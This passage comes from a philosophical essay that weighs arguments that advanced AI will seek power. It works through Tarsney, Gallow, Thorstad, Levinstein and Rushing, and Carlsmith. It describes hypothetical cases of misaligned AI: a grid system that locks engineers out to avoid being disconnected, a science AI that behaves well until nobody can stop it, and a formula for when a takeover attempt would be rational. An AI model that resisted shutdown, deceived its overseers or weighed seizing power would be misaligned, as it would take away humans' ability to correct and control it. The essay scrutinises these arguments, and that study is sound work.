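Tarsney quotes Gallow's complaint and accepts that his own results on inclusion and interiority might look too trivial to be interesting. But he denies that they are tautologies, "except perhaps in a sense in which every mathematical truth is a tautology", and gives two reasons why they are worth having.

If X gives more power than Y in the interiority sense, an agent strictly prefers X, so it will make at least a small sacrifice or take a small risk to get there. Suppose an agent rates its present position at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a more powerful position at 0.6. If trying for the better position carries a probability p of an outcome it rates at 0, trying is worth (1 − p) × 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 it gets by staying whenever p is below one sixth. If X gives more power only in the inclusion sense, some agents would take a risk to get to X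 and others wouldn't, but none would take any risk to get to Y instead.

Gallow's definition of power as a cost-free ability can't yield this result, because it excludes the costs from the start.

Tarsney's other reason is that the theorems cover some more specific claims about what AI systems would find useful. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, the one that results from doing nothing. An agent that survives can usually bring about the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. So survival gives more power than destruction in the sense of inclusion, and usually in the sense of interiority. Free information is similar, because an agent that learns something can always act as if it hadn't. Tarsney admits that both cases are somewhat idealised, and that the case of money and other resources is quite a bit more so.

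Gallow and Tarsney are each partly right. Readers can learn things from Tarsney's theorems that aren't obvious from the definitions, as they can from a proof about even numbers. But no observation of an AI system could count for or against the theorems. If a system turned down extra power, they would still be true, and we would conclude that the system wasn't maximising expected utility or that the offer didn't really extend its options in every direction.

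Both of these are factual questions, and an argument about real systems depends on the answers. Tarsney calls the assumption about expected utility "undeniably" substantive. Carlsmith doesn't make this assumption. By his definition, a system can be an agentic planner without maximising anything, so Tarsney's theorems may not apply to every APS system. Tarsney also says that real options will rarely if ever satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most choices open up some possibilities and close off others. A person who becomes head of state can do many things they couldn't before, but can no longer go for a quiet walk. He thinks the theorems may still be useful approximations, just as results about free information are useful even though information is almost never free.

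### Choices that power can't rank

Tarsney proves, assuming only his conditions on random agents, that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which of the two a random agent would probably choose.

His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. With a *veto*, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine then have a probability of 1/9 each. With a *boost*, it can give one outcome a probability of 3/12, and the other nine then have 1/12 each. Which gives more power depends on what the agent is like.

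| | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| An easily pleased agent, which rates nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| An agent that is hard to please, which rates one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easily pleased agent uses the veto to remove the one outcome it dislikes, and is then certain to be satisfied. The agent that is hard to please prefers the boost, since a veto would still leave eight bad outcomes. Tarsney's conditions allow a distribution in which nearly all agents are of the first type, and also one in which nearly all are of the second. So any ranking of the veto and the boost, even a tie, will be wrong for some of the distributions his conditions allow.

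Tarsney concludes that a notion of power derived purely from first principles or conceptual analysis will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. A ranking that is both complete and predictive requires information about the goals that a particular process produces. The POWER formula gives every state a number, but only after somebody has chosen D, and choosing D means making an assumption about goals.

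Extreme amounts of power are an important exception. Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that maximises expected utility, no position can be better than this, whatever its goals, because it can pick its favourite outcome. Being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is nearly as good. So if an AI system had a good chance of getting near-absolute power, people could say that this would be very useful to it without knowing much about its goals, unless its prospects were already excellent or the attempt would require great sacrifices. Tarsney thinks people may learn relatively little from the general usefulness of power in a world with many competing agents, where even the most powerful can't hope for near-absolute power.

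The exception helps the argument only if some AI system could get absolute power. Such power would be useful by definition, but it doesn't follow that anyone can have it.

### Three things that people call power

The definitions so far all concern an agent's ability to get what it wants. People who worry about AI and power usually mean something else by "power", such as control over the electricity supply or the army. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) distinguish three senses of "power" and argue that the case for existential risk relies on the ambiguity between them.

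*Resource control* is the ability to allocate, withhold and otherwise control resources that matter to humanity, including other people's labour and decisions. The President of the United States has a lot of it. Control over one of Jupiter's moons doesn't count, even if it might be useful for some purpose, because humanity doesn't depend on that moon.

*Goal robustness* means being well placed to achieve a particular goal even if circumstances change. Chess players try to control the centre of the board early in a game because this tends to help whatever the opponent does later. In another example, two people are taking the bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, that person still catches the flight. What makes an agent robust depends on its goal and its abilities. Money isn't much help to somebody who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a car is a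 poor way to get to work for somebody who can't drive.

The third sense is *goal-agnostic power*. An agent has this if an observer who doesn't know what it wants should still expect it to get what it wants. Turner's formula uses this sense of power. This kind of power depends partly on what the observer believes about the agent's likely goals, and Levinstein and Rushing note that those beliefs don't matter to the AI system itself. They think the notion is helpful for forecasting but less directly connected to the danger.

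The presidency shows how the three can differ. It gives its holder enormous resource control but only some goal-agnostic power, because it gets in the way of many aims, such as playing professional baseball or avoiding the press. Whether it makes someone more robust depends on the person's goal. Levinstein and Rushing guess that most people would take an easy $10 million, but that many would actively avoid becoming president.

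For an argument about existential risk to work, power must be useful to an AI system, and losing it must hurt people. No sense of the word "power" makes both true by definition.

| Sense of "power" | Is it useful to the system by definition? | Does it threaten people by definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Resource control | No. It depends on the system's goal and abilities. | Nearly. Whoever has enough of it decides what happens to the things people need. |
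| Goal robustness | Nearly. It means being well placed to reach the goal. | No. Many goals need nothing that people would miss. |
| Goal-agnostic power | Only on average, over the goals that an observer thinks likely. | No. It concerns what the agent can achieve and not what others lose. |

Here is an argument that slides between the senses.

1. Any AI system with a distant goal would benefit from having more power.
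2. Control over the money, energy and materials that people depend on is power.
3. So any AI system with a distant goal would benefit from having more control over the money, energy and materials that people depend on.

Premise 1 is very plausible if "power" means goal robustness, and premise 2 is true if the word means resource control. The conclusion follows only if "power" means the same thing in both premises. If it means goal robustness throughout, premise 2 becomes the claim that controlling what people depend on always puts a system in a better position to reach its goal, which is false for many goals. If it means resource control throughout, premise 1 is the conclusion itself, which still needs an argument.

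Levinstein and Rushing illustrate the gap with an AI system whose goal is to calculate the digits of π, which requires computer chips. If the system needs a plan that will survive surprises, it might do better to keep a healthy economy going than to seize chip factories, because such an economy can produce chips, improve their design and recover from disasters. It might even engineer hardy microbes to do the calculation and spread them through the galaxy. These plans could make the system very robust even though it would control few of the things that people need.

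They don't conclude that such systems would be harmless. Taking control could be one of an AI system's best options if it regarded humans as a threat to its survival, or needed huge amounts of a raw material that people also need. They think nobody should be very confident either way without knowing the system's goal and how it could reliably achieve it. They put the chance that an advanced general AI will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25 percent.

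Carlsmith uses "power" in both senses. He defines it by its usefulness for many objectives, which is closest to the goal-agnostic sense, while his examples of power-seeking (hacking, taking money, manipulating politics) mostly concern resource control. But he connects the two with a separate factual claim about which resources are useful, and a reader who notices that claim can dispute it. Someone makes the mistake when they take his phrase "almost by definition" to cover the money and the computers as well.

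### Power that costs nobody anything

An agent can have a lot of power in the formal sense without anyone else losing anything. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested a different topping, the rest would defer. Each friend can therefore bring about any outcome with certainty, which by Tarsney's definition means they all have absolute power at the same time.

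He thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because one can then be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. That seems right, and it describes an AI system with unintended goals better than the pizza example does. But the conflict comes from what the parties want and how they treat each other, so we can't say how much people would lose until we describe both.

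Thorstad raises the same issue about Turner's formula. He says it isn't surprising that an artificial agent would want power if power means being in a better position to achieve its goals. But an agent whose goal is to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales would want this too. We can't tell whether the agent's success would disempower people without knowing its goals and what would satisfy them. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) also notes that the results in this tradition most directly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which are not the same as gaining power over humanity.

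Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents which care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others in their environment. But they write that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents.

### Money, computers and influence

Carlsmith appeals to experience to connect the definition to the world. He lists money, material goods, computing power, infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence. *If* controlling these resources would help an AI system pursue its objectives in its environment, he writes, then a sufficiently sophisticated and strategically aware planner will take this into account. He then says that such resources are "empirically" useful for a very wide variety of objectives.

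He also cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to depend on controlling the objects. The hiders barricaded themselves in with blocks, the seekers used a ramp to get over the barricade, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it.

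In that world, blocks and ramps were at least a small version of power in Carlsmith's sense, because they helped with two opposite objectives. This was a fact about the simulation, which nobody could have learned by thinking about the word "power". It would have been false if the walls had been impossible to climb and the blocks impossible to move. Carlsmith notes that the environment was very simple and that the experimenters were not trying to discourage the agents from taking control of objects.

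The experience with money and influence covers far more cases, but nearly all of them involve people and human organisations. People need food and housing, and they can own property and sign contracts, but an AI system might have none of these needs or abilities. Money is useful only to a system that can get somebody to accept it. But companies will mostly build AI systems to do the kinds of work that people now do, in the same economy, and computing power is an input to nearly everything such a system does. It would be strange if extra computing power, or protection from being switched off, were useless for most of the goals these systems might have.

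It is less clear how far this usefulness extends. Levinstein and Rushing give the example of a great mathematician who wants enough money to live on and would cross the street for an extra $10 million. But she may well not spend years getting rich, because she would rather be proving theorems. Observations that a resource is useful to nearly everyone therefore don't show that very large amounts of it are worth the sacrifices needed to get them, and Carlsmith's later premises concern very large amounts.

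The argument therefore still needs a factual claim, that having more control over money, computers and influence than the designers intended would make most of the goals that APS systems will actually have easier to achieve in the circumstances in which people use them. This has to hold even at a scale where people would lose control of things they depend on. Everyday experience supports the claim fairly well for survival and modest amounts of computing power. Supporting it for control of a whole society requires evidence about the goals that training produces and about what else the systems could do to achieve them. Whether a system would try to gain power that is useful to it is a separate question.

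## If power is useful, does it follow that a planning AI will seek it?

Something can be very useful to have and still not be worth pursuing. Gallow's example is becoming a billionaire. The money might help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to get it, because he values his time more than the wealth and might well fail.

Gallow criticizes a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom states the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, roughly that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Bostrom writes that these means would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow rejects this inference because whether it is rational to pursue something depends on how much effort and resources the pursuit takes,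 how likely it is to succeed, what happens if it fails, and what else the agent could be doing.

The word "incentive" makes the gap easy to miss. Someone who says that Sia, Gallow's superintelligent agent with unknown desires, "will be incentivised" to gain resources may mean that resources would be valuable to her once she had them, or that it would be rational for her to seek them. Gallow calls this a motte-and-bailey, which means defending an easy claim when challenged but relying on a harder one otherwise.

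The substitution test also shows that the usefulness of power doesn't imply that agents will seek it. Under Carlsmith's definition of power, "Power is useful to many agents" is almost a logical truth. But "Many agents will seek power" becomes "Many agents will try to get the type of thing that helps many agents pursue many objectives", which is false in any world where the drawbacks of getting such things usually outweigh the benefits.

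Some people reply that getting power would have far fewer downsides for a superintelligence than for humans. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can call the downsides small for Sia without assuming something about her desires. This is only partly convincing, because greater ability can raise the chance of success and shorten the work whatever the agent wants. But how much the agent minds the delay or the side effects still depends on its desires. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, any time she spends gathering resources she doesn't need is wasted, however clever she is.

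Gallow also tests the harder claim by supposing that Sia's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He finds that she would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. He finds no such lean towards survival, resources, new technology or improving her own mind.

### Three claims of rising strength

Thorstad splits Bostrom's statement in much the same way, and adds a claim about scale.

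| Claim | What it amounts to | Thorstad's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Certain things would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve in a wide range of situations. | Money would help him with many of his goals. |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. | He very much hopes to receive his monthly pay. |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. | Very few people seek total control over humanity, and most find the idea unappealing. |

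Goal Realization is about goals, while Goal Pursuit is about agents, which usually have several goals at once. Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He has plenty of uses for the money, but he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So an agent's other goals can stop it from pursuing something useful, even without the effort or risk that deters Gallow's would-be billionaire. Thorstad concludes that defenders of the argument must show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's disempowerment to gain power.

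Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is somewhat stronger than Carlsmith's premises require. His Power-Seeking premise is about *some* deployed systems, not a wide range of intelligent agents. His Disempowerment premise is about power-seeking that adds up across systems, so no single system has to seek control of the whole world. But even this weaker version is a claim about what AI systems will do, and it doesn't follow from Goal Realization.

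### How Carlsmith connects the two

Carlsmith tries to close the gap with his own hypothesis, which he also calls Instrumental Convergence. It concerns APS systems that are not fully aligned and whose misaligned behaviour comes partly from strategically aware planning towards problematic objectives. On this hypothesis, we should expect "in general and by default" that such systems aren't fully PS-aligned either.

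This conclusion means only that the system would seek power in unintended ways in some physically possible situation, but the six premises need a claim about the situations that systems will actually encounter. Carlsmith has since acknowledged that moving from the first claim to the second requires a much broader assessment of how well people can control a system's objectives, abilities and circumstances.

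Behind the hypothesis is a prediction about individual systems. Suppose that

- in some circumstance C, a system plans towards problematic objectives,
- gaining or keeping power in C would serve those objectives, and
- the system's model of the world is good enough for it to see this.

Then, by default, we should expect the system to seek power in C.

Carlsmith makes two remarks about this reasoning that are hard to reconcile. He writes that instrumental convergence is "not a conceptual claim, but rather an empirical claim" about a wide variety of APS systems. Later in the same discussion, he says he has tried to build "something like the validity of such predictions" into his definitions of planning and strategic awareness. In his replies to a reviewer, in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he adds that strategically aware planners are "by (intentional) definition"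 in a position to notice and respond to incentives to gain power.

His definition of planning explains the second remark. A system counts as a planner if it is close enough to an ideal planner to justify similar predictions. The closer it has to be, the harder it is for a system to count as a planner if it sees a useful way to gain power and doesn't take it. If the standard is strict enough, the prediction about circumstance C becomes true by definition.

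### A grid system that never considers seeking power

Carlsmith offers a good test case, a new version of the electrical grid system that sends electricity only to town A. This version is an APS system and plans strategically to keep town A supplied, but it never considers plans that involve seeking power. Suppose engineers come to disconnect it. The system has enough information to work out that locking them out of the control room would help town A, but its search for plans never turns up that option.

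Carlsmith thinks the definitions don't rule this system out, since he calls it an APS system and says it is possible in principle. Much of what he says about planners supports this view. A planner doesn't have to maximise anything or plan in every circumstance, and humans meet his standard although the ideal predicts their behaviour only some of the time.

But a strict reader could object that the grid system lacks strategic awareness. Carlsmith counts a system's knowledge only if the system uses it in planning, and the grid system never uses what it knows about gaining power. He could answer that the system plans with a model that contains this knowledge, even if it never consults that part. His wording allows either reading, but the second, less demanding one fits his own description of the case better.

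| | Strong reading: an APS system takes account of useful ways to gain power | Weak reading: an APS system knows enough to do so, but might not |
|---|---|---|
| Is the grid system an APS system? | No | Yes |
| Is the prediction about C true by definition? | Nearly | No |
| What needs evidence? | That such thorough planners will be feasible and in demand | That training won't often produce planners with this blind spot |

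On the strong reading, fewer systems qualify, so Possibility and Incentives become bolder claims. Carlsmith gives Possibility a 65 percent chance, and Incentives 80 percent if Possibility is true, mainly because planning and strategic awareness are so useful. But a power company that wants a well-run grid could get the same work from a system with or without the blind spot, so usefulness alone doesn't show that anyone will want the more thorough planner.

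Carlsmith could say that blind spots are hard to create, so the thorough planner is the only kind people can easily build. This would be enough to support the premise in his broad sense of "incentive", which covers flammable tables. But it is a claim about what training produces, and the weak reading leaves that question open too. The definition affects which premise needs the evidence, but the evidence needed is much the same either way.

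The strong reading also makes APS systems harder to recognise. If the engineers watched the grid system route electricity for a year, they would learn that it plans about electricity. They would also need to know what it does when it has a chance to gain power before they could classify it as an APS system. But they were supposed to learn what it does with that chance from the prediction.

The prediction could also become true by definition because of how we describe a system's objectives. Carlsmith notes that a tendency to rule out certain plans may sometimes be part of those objectives. In one of his examples, several AI components run a company. One generates plans, another predicts what they would earn, and another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. We could say that the combined system's objective is to make money and that it searches only among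 lawful plans, or that its objective is to make money lawfully. On the second description, gaining power illegally wouldn't serve its objective.

Choosing between these descriptions may be harmless in itself. But if observers can say, every time a system turns down useful power, that it must have had an objective against taking it, no behaviour could count against the prediction. To keep the prediction factual, they have to work out a system's objectives from other evidence before they see whether it seeks power.

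### Would the blind spot be hard to train?

Carlsmith argues that systems like this one may be hard to produce. The grid system's model of the world represents what power would do for it, and the system uses that model to pursue a problematic objective, yet it must skip every useful plan for gaining power. He says this "naively" feels like "a delicate dance". But he also notes that developers will presumably train strongly against any power-seeking they can observe, which may teach systems habits of thought that steer away from such plans. If that proves easy, he writes, it would be great news for safety.

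Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, suggested a comparison with people, who rarely consider murdering anyone, perhaps because others have taught them not to. Carlsmith replies that murder hardly ever serves a person's objectives, since most people object to it and would also face other bad consequences, so it makes sense not to think about it. He expects that people whom murder regularly benefits, such as sociopaths in violent and lawless places, consider it much more often. That seems plausible, but it is a guess about how experience shapes what people consider, and it doesn't follow from the definition of a planner.

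Another objection is that many people plan well and understand the world without being especially hungry for power. Carlsmith replies that their restraint depends on their circumstances. They are about as capable as their peers, they face laws and social pressure, and many forms of power-seeking would violate ethical constraints they care about. He says that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though they wouldn't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company.

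This is consistent with Gallow's point that what it takes to get the money matters. But collecting the cheque needn't wrong anyone, so the example doesn't show what people would do in Thorstad's bank, where the money might be easy to take but belongs to somebody else. An AI system that takes power against its designers' wishes is more like the bank robber.

### Garfinkel's objections

Garfinkel, whose review Carlsmith was replying to, found the section on alignment the least convincing part of the report. He accepts that for the vast majority of possible objectives, defined over a detailed enough model of the world, the best policy includes harmful ways of gaining power. He calls this the conceptual version of instrumental convergence, and he doesn't see why Carlsmith's empirical version would follow from it.

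One of his examples is a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. If it turns the engine on, it can change its speed at each of several steps. With five steps and three possible changes at each, the car has 3⁵ = 243 possible journeys with the engine on and one with it off. If every journey gets a random score, leaving the engine off is best once in 244 times. With ten possible changes at each step, that falls to once in 100,001 times.

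Turning the engine on is therefore useful for nearly every objective the car could have. But if people want the engine off, they can give the car negative feedback whenever it turns the engine on, and it will soon learn not to. Adding more speeds doesn't make this any harder, so in this case we learn very little about the difficulty of training by counting possible objectives. Garfinkel points out that the car can't plan, and he has some sympathy for the view that planning would add substantially to the risk.

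The system in another of his examples does plan. Its developers train it to avoid harming people and to stay away from doors marked "FIRE EXIT". They give it plenty of negative feedback for anything close to violence, so it learns to rate violent plans very low. But the training environment contains only one fire exit, so the system learns to avoid that door rather than fire exits in general. In a new building it sometimes walks through a fire exit, but it still doesn't hurt anyone.

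This system is misaligned in Carlsmith's sense, but it doesn't seek power. It also has no blind spot, because it can consider a violent plan, see that the plan would work, and reject it, so no "delicate dance" is necessary. Carlsmith's report mentions a similar possibility, in which the grid system gives very low ratings to plans that involve unintended power-seeking. He replies to Garfinkel that giving too little weight to a rule about fire exits does seem less likely to create a reason to seek power than wanting to bring about some result, and says he needs to be clearer about this.

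Garfinkel also doubts that human behaviour supports the hypothesis. Violence and manipulation were often advantageous during human evolution. As he remembers the high-end estimates, people who passed on their genes may have committed an average of about a quarter of a murder each. Developers would almost never reward an AI system for such acts. He is somewhat reassured that many people treat them as nearly off-limits despite this evolutionary history.

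Carlsmith's most serious reply concerns deception. He worries less that people will reward visibly bad behaviour than that they will reward good behaviour with a bad motive. Suppose that training first gives a science AI the objective of learning as much as possible. The system might then plan to behave well until nobody can stop it, because it would learn more that way. Training would reward its good behaviour and leave the objective intact. So a system could come to seek power even though its developers trained against it. Carlsmith admits that this is "a pretty specific kind of story" and that we should be clear about how much the argument relies on it. The story could be false, because the system might never form such an objective, or its developers might detect the deception.

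This disagreement greatly affects the estimates. Garfinkel gives Alignment Difficulty a 15 percent chance, given the earlier premises, while Carlsmith gives it 40 percent. Garfinkel calls this their most important disagreement, although he is also less confident about Possibility. His estimates for all six premises multiply to 0.4 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 5 percent at the time.

### The argument without agents or objectives

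Some of Garfinkel's doubts are about the word "objectives". He describes a couch potato who plays video games, runs errands and occasionally thinks about going to the gym. This person is a strategically aware planner, but hardly the kind the phrase brings to mind. Garfinkel thinks that talk of objectives makes harmless behaviour sound like a fragile balance, as if thousands of powerful rockets were strapped to an object and it would stay still only if every one were placed correctly. He would often rather talk about behaviour and the processes that shape it.

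Carlsmith agrees that the couch potato qualifies, but adds that even a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He thinks the hard part is building something equally harmless that outperforms humans at science, strategy or persuasion, but he grants that many excellent scientists are like couch potatoes in other respects.

In a footnote to his report, Carlsmith tries to state the argument without words like "agent" and "objective". It goes roughly as follows.

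1. A system's behaviour brings about a certain type of outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances.
2. We should expect this behaviour to carry over to circumstance C.
3. In C, seeking power would bring about that type of outcome.
4. So we should expect the system to seek power in C.

This version makes it much easier to see that step 2, on which nearly everything depends, is a factual claim and not a definition. Suppose developers trained the grid system to supply town A in thousands of simulated storms, and penalised it whenever it interfered with the engineers. In a real storm, it might try to supply town A by any means, or it might supply town A and leave the engineers alone. Both behaviours fit the training equally well. Carlsmith concedes that the case for expecting power-seeking is weaker if training has selected against observable power-seeking. He still thinks the argument is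 strongest when it assumes that something like planning towards objectives will develop.

### Carlsmith's later framework

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith separates several conditions that his earlier definitions conflated. He focuses on the extreme case of an AI system that tries to take over the world. Such a system must be able to plan, its behaviour in this case must come from planning, and it must stick to its plan. It must care about bringing about some outcome, and that concern must extend far enough into the future for a takeover to succeed and be useful. He also lists "takeover-inclusive search", meaning that the plans the system considers include one for taking over.

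A planner whose search leaves out a takeover might reject the idea if it came up, or might act on it. Someone you ask for coffee probably won't consider conquering the world to make sure you get it, and would reject the idea at once if it occurred to them. A sociopath might not think of robbing an elderly neighbour, but would do it if the idea occurred to him. The grid system with the blind spot is like the sociopath, because seeking power would have served its objective.

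Making takeover-inclusive search a separate condition improves the argument, because a reader can accept that a system plans and still ask which plans it considers. But Carlsmith's support for the condition is brief. He says that takeover-inclusive search results from a system being smart enough to understand takeover and "sufficiently inclusive" in its search, but a sufficiently inclusive search includes takeover plans by definition. The claim that effective planners smarter than humans search this way by default is factual, and it needs evidence about how such systems search.

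The framework then asks whether a takeover attempt would be rational for the system. Carlsmith doesn't write this as an equation, and doesn't assume that the parts combine so simply, but a rough version is that the system will make the attempt if

p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > B

Here p is the chance of success, A is how much the system values having taken over, and I is how much it minds what it must do to take over. F is the value it places on a failed attempt, and B is the value of the best alternative that doesn't involve a takeover.

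Carlsmith considers an AI system that is tasked with making at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has done so. Suppose that this is the system's only goal and that it already assigns a probability of 99.9 percent to having made a paperclip, so B is 0.999. A takeover that is certain to succeed and would remove all doubt is worth 1, slightly more than B. But if there is a 1 percent chance that the attempt fails and somebody destroys the paperclip, the attempt is worth only 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, which is less than B, so the system does better not to try.

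Power is useful to the system in both cases, so its usefulness can't determine whether the system seeks it. Carlsmith says the classic argument relies heavily on systems that could take over very easily and in many ways. For such a system, the risk of failure hardly matters, and it can probably find a route that avoids whatever it objects to doing. When a takeover is harder, the details of what the system wants matter a great deal.

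Carlsmith writes in a footnote that his 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of neglecting these details. When a critic pressed him, he pointed out that the report does discuss costs and constraints, but agreed that its treatment of instrumental convergence is one of its weakest parts. In a February 2025 essay, he again says he had left the idea "too amorphous". He still expects AI agents by default to meet the conditions about planning and caring about outcomes, or something close to them, but he finds it much less clear that seeking power will be rational for them, even if they are superintelligent. He sees no clean argument that systems that can't take over very easily will seek power in harmful ways, only a collection of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier.

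## Does calling a system misaligned already say that it will seek power on a large scale?

Whether a takeover would be rational for a system depends on how much its wants differ from people's, and calling it misaligned doesn't specify how much. Writers on AI risk also differ in whether they apply the word to a system's goals, its behaviour, its intentions or the results of its actions.

### Five definitions of misalignment

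Thorstad quotes Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who call goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective," and Leonard Dung, who calls a system misaligned if its goals or values don't correspond to the ones its designers want it to have. Carlsmith's definition covers only unintended behaviour that comes from problems with the system's objectives.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a system *intent aligned* with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Happening to want the same thing isn't enough. In Carlsmith's illustration, a system that wants as many apples as possible doesn't qualify just because the person wants that too. It has to make its best guess about whether the person would want apples or oranges, and act on that. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, calls a system *impact aligned* if it doesn't do things that people would judge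 bad or dangerous, whatever it is trying to do.

The definitions differ even on simple cases. In a case adapted from Thorstad, a canteen's menu planner slightly overvalues people drinking green tea and orders a little more of it than anybody asked for. In an example of Carlsmith's, Bob wants as many paperclips as possible and builds Fred, who wants the same thing. In a third case, a farm adviser means well but has a false belief about a pesticide, and its advice poisons a river.

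| What makes a system misaligned | Menu planner | Fred | Farm adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals that are undesirable for humans | Misaligned | Misaligned | Aligned |
| Goals other than those the designers want | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Unintended behaviour from faulty objectives | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Not trying to do what the user wants | Misaligned, as far as the tea is its own aim | Depends on whether he would stop if Bob changed his mind | Aligned |
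| Causing bad outcomes | Aligned, unless spare tea counts as bad | Misaligned, once he does harm | Misaligned |

None of these definitions mentions power. The menu planner is misaligned under most of them but threatens nobody. Fred might well seize a steelworks even though he has exactly the goal that Bob wanted him to have. Carlsmith accepts that Fred's efforts could kill Bob while Fred remained fully aligned with him. Impact misalignment does imply harm, but the harm needn't involve power, as in the poisoned river example.

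Small changes of wording also affect which behaviour counts as misaligned. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe misaligned behaviour as behaviour "contrary to designers' intentions" and do not mention objectives. Taken literally, this includes the farm adviser's mistake, which Carlsmith excludes.

Hubinger also defines "intent aligned" differently from Christiano. In the version Carlsmith quotes, an agent is intent aligned if the best possible policy for its objective would be aligned with humans. Applying this means imagining that the system pursues its objective perfectly, and a small flaw in the menu planner's goal might then have enormous effects. Carlsmith doesn't use this standard. He doubts that there is a single correct answer to what an all-powerful version of an agent would do, and gives the example of an "omnipotent version of my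 mom's dog". He asks instead how the actual system, with its actual abilities, responds to the inputs it could get.

### Thorstad's dilemma

Thorstad thinks that a common informal argument for catastrophic power-seeking depends on how much "misaligned" means. It goes roughly like this.

1. People will soon develop and deploy many kinds of misaligned agents.
2. Misaligned agents would probably pursue certain things, such as power, so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.
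3. So a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things that far.

Suppose "misaligned" is used in a weak sense, so that any system with an undesirable goal counts. Thorstad says it would then be unsurprising if artificial agents were misaligned to some degree, since a system that valued green tea slightly too much would count. But premise 2 would cover systems like the menu planner, and nobody has a reason to believe it is true of them.

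To support premise 2, "misaligned" needs a much stronger sense, and he suggests two. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent puts much less disvalue on some types of human disempowerment than it should. In *rapid swamping*, an agent values some goal so much that an achievable amount of success could outweigh the disvalue of disempowering people. Such agents are plainly dangerous, but premise 1 is then hard to accept, because someone has to show that people will build and deploy them.

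A rough calculation shows how the strong senses differ. Let D be the disvalue an agent assigns to disempowering humanity, and G the extra value it could gain for its other goals by doing so. If the attempt is certain to succeed, the agent prefers it when G is greater than D.

- Suppose that D should be 1,000,000 and the agent's D is only 1,000. This is catastrophic underweighting. But if the agent could gain at most 10 by disempowering people, it still won't do it.
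- Suppose that D is 1,000,000, exactly as it should be, but the agent values every paperclip at 1 and could make a billion of them. This is rapid swamping. The agent will disempower people if it needs to do so to make the paperclips, but not if it can make nearly as many without hurting anyone.

So even in the strong senses of "misaligned", catastrophic power-seeking doesn't quite follow by definition. Disempowering people would also have to get the agent a lot more of what it wants, and the attempt would have to be likely enough to work.

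Defenders of the argument can use the same calculation to reply about the tea. The menu planner could be "slightly" wrong about the value of each cup, and small errors add up. If it overvalues every cup by a thousandth of a unit, however many people drink, then a little over a billion extra cups would outweigh a disvalue of 1,000,000. If its interest in tea tapers off after the first few hundred cups, this never happens. Bales and colleagues warn that a very capable system whose motives differ "even slightly" from ours might resemble the genies in stories, who grant wishes in disastrous ways. Whether the system would do so depends partly on whether training produces goals that taper off, and calling it "misaligned" doesn't settle this.

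A conflict between AI systems' goals and human goals doesn't by itself imply large-scale power-seeking either. Herman Cappelen and colleagues argue that such a conflict will arise because companies will build AI workers that pursue long-term aims and promote some people's welfare over other people's. Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that nation-states already do both. They invest for the long term, keep armies in peacetime, favour their own citizens and come into serious conflict with other people. One could still reasonably doubt that a very powerful state would destroy humanity, unless somebody described how the conflict would lead to that.

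### Which sense does Carlsmith use?

Carlsmith uses the word "misaligned" differently in the short and full forms of his argument. In the short form, in the abstract of his report, Alignment Difficulty is the claim that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Power-Seeking is the claim that some of these misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.

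In this form, a capable system with a liking for green tea counts as misaligned. That makes Alignment Difficulty easier to accept, but leaves Power-Seeking as the only premise connecting a flawed goal to a struggle for power. Thorstad uses very similar wording, taken from Carlsmith's later chapter, and his dilemma is a good objection to it.

In its full form, Alignment Difficulty is only about systems that would seek power in unintended ways if deployed. The tea-loving system doesn't count unless its love of tea leads it to do something like break into the supplier's accounts. Fewer systems qualify, so the premise is harder to establish, but anyone who accepts it has already accepted part of Power-Seeking. Combining Alignment Difficulty as worded in the abstract with Power-Seeking as worded in the body of the report would leave a gap in the argument.

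The full form has a milder version of the same problem, because "misaligned power-seeking" can also be trivial or grave.

### Alignment Difficulty after substitution

With its definitions written out, Alignment Difficulty becomes roughly the following.

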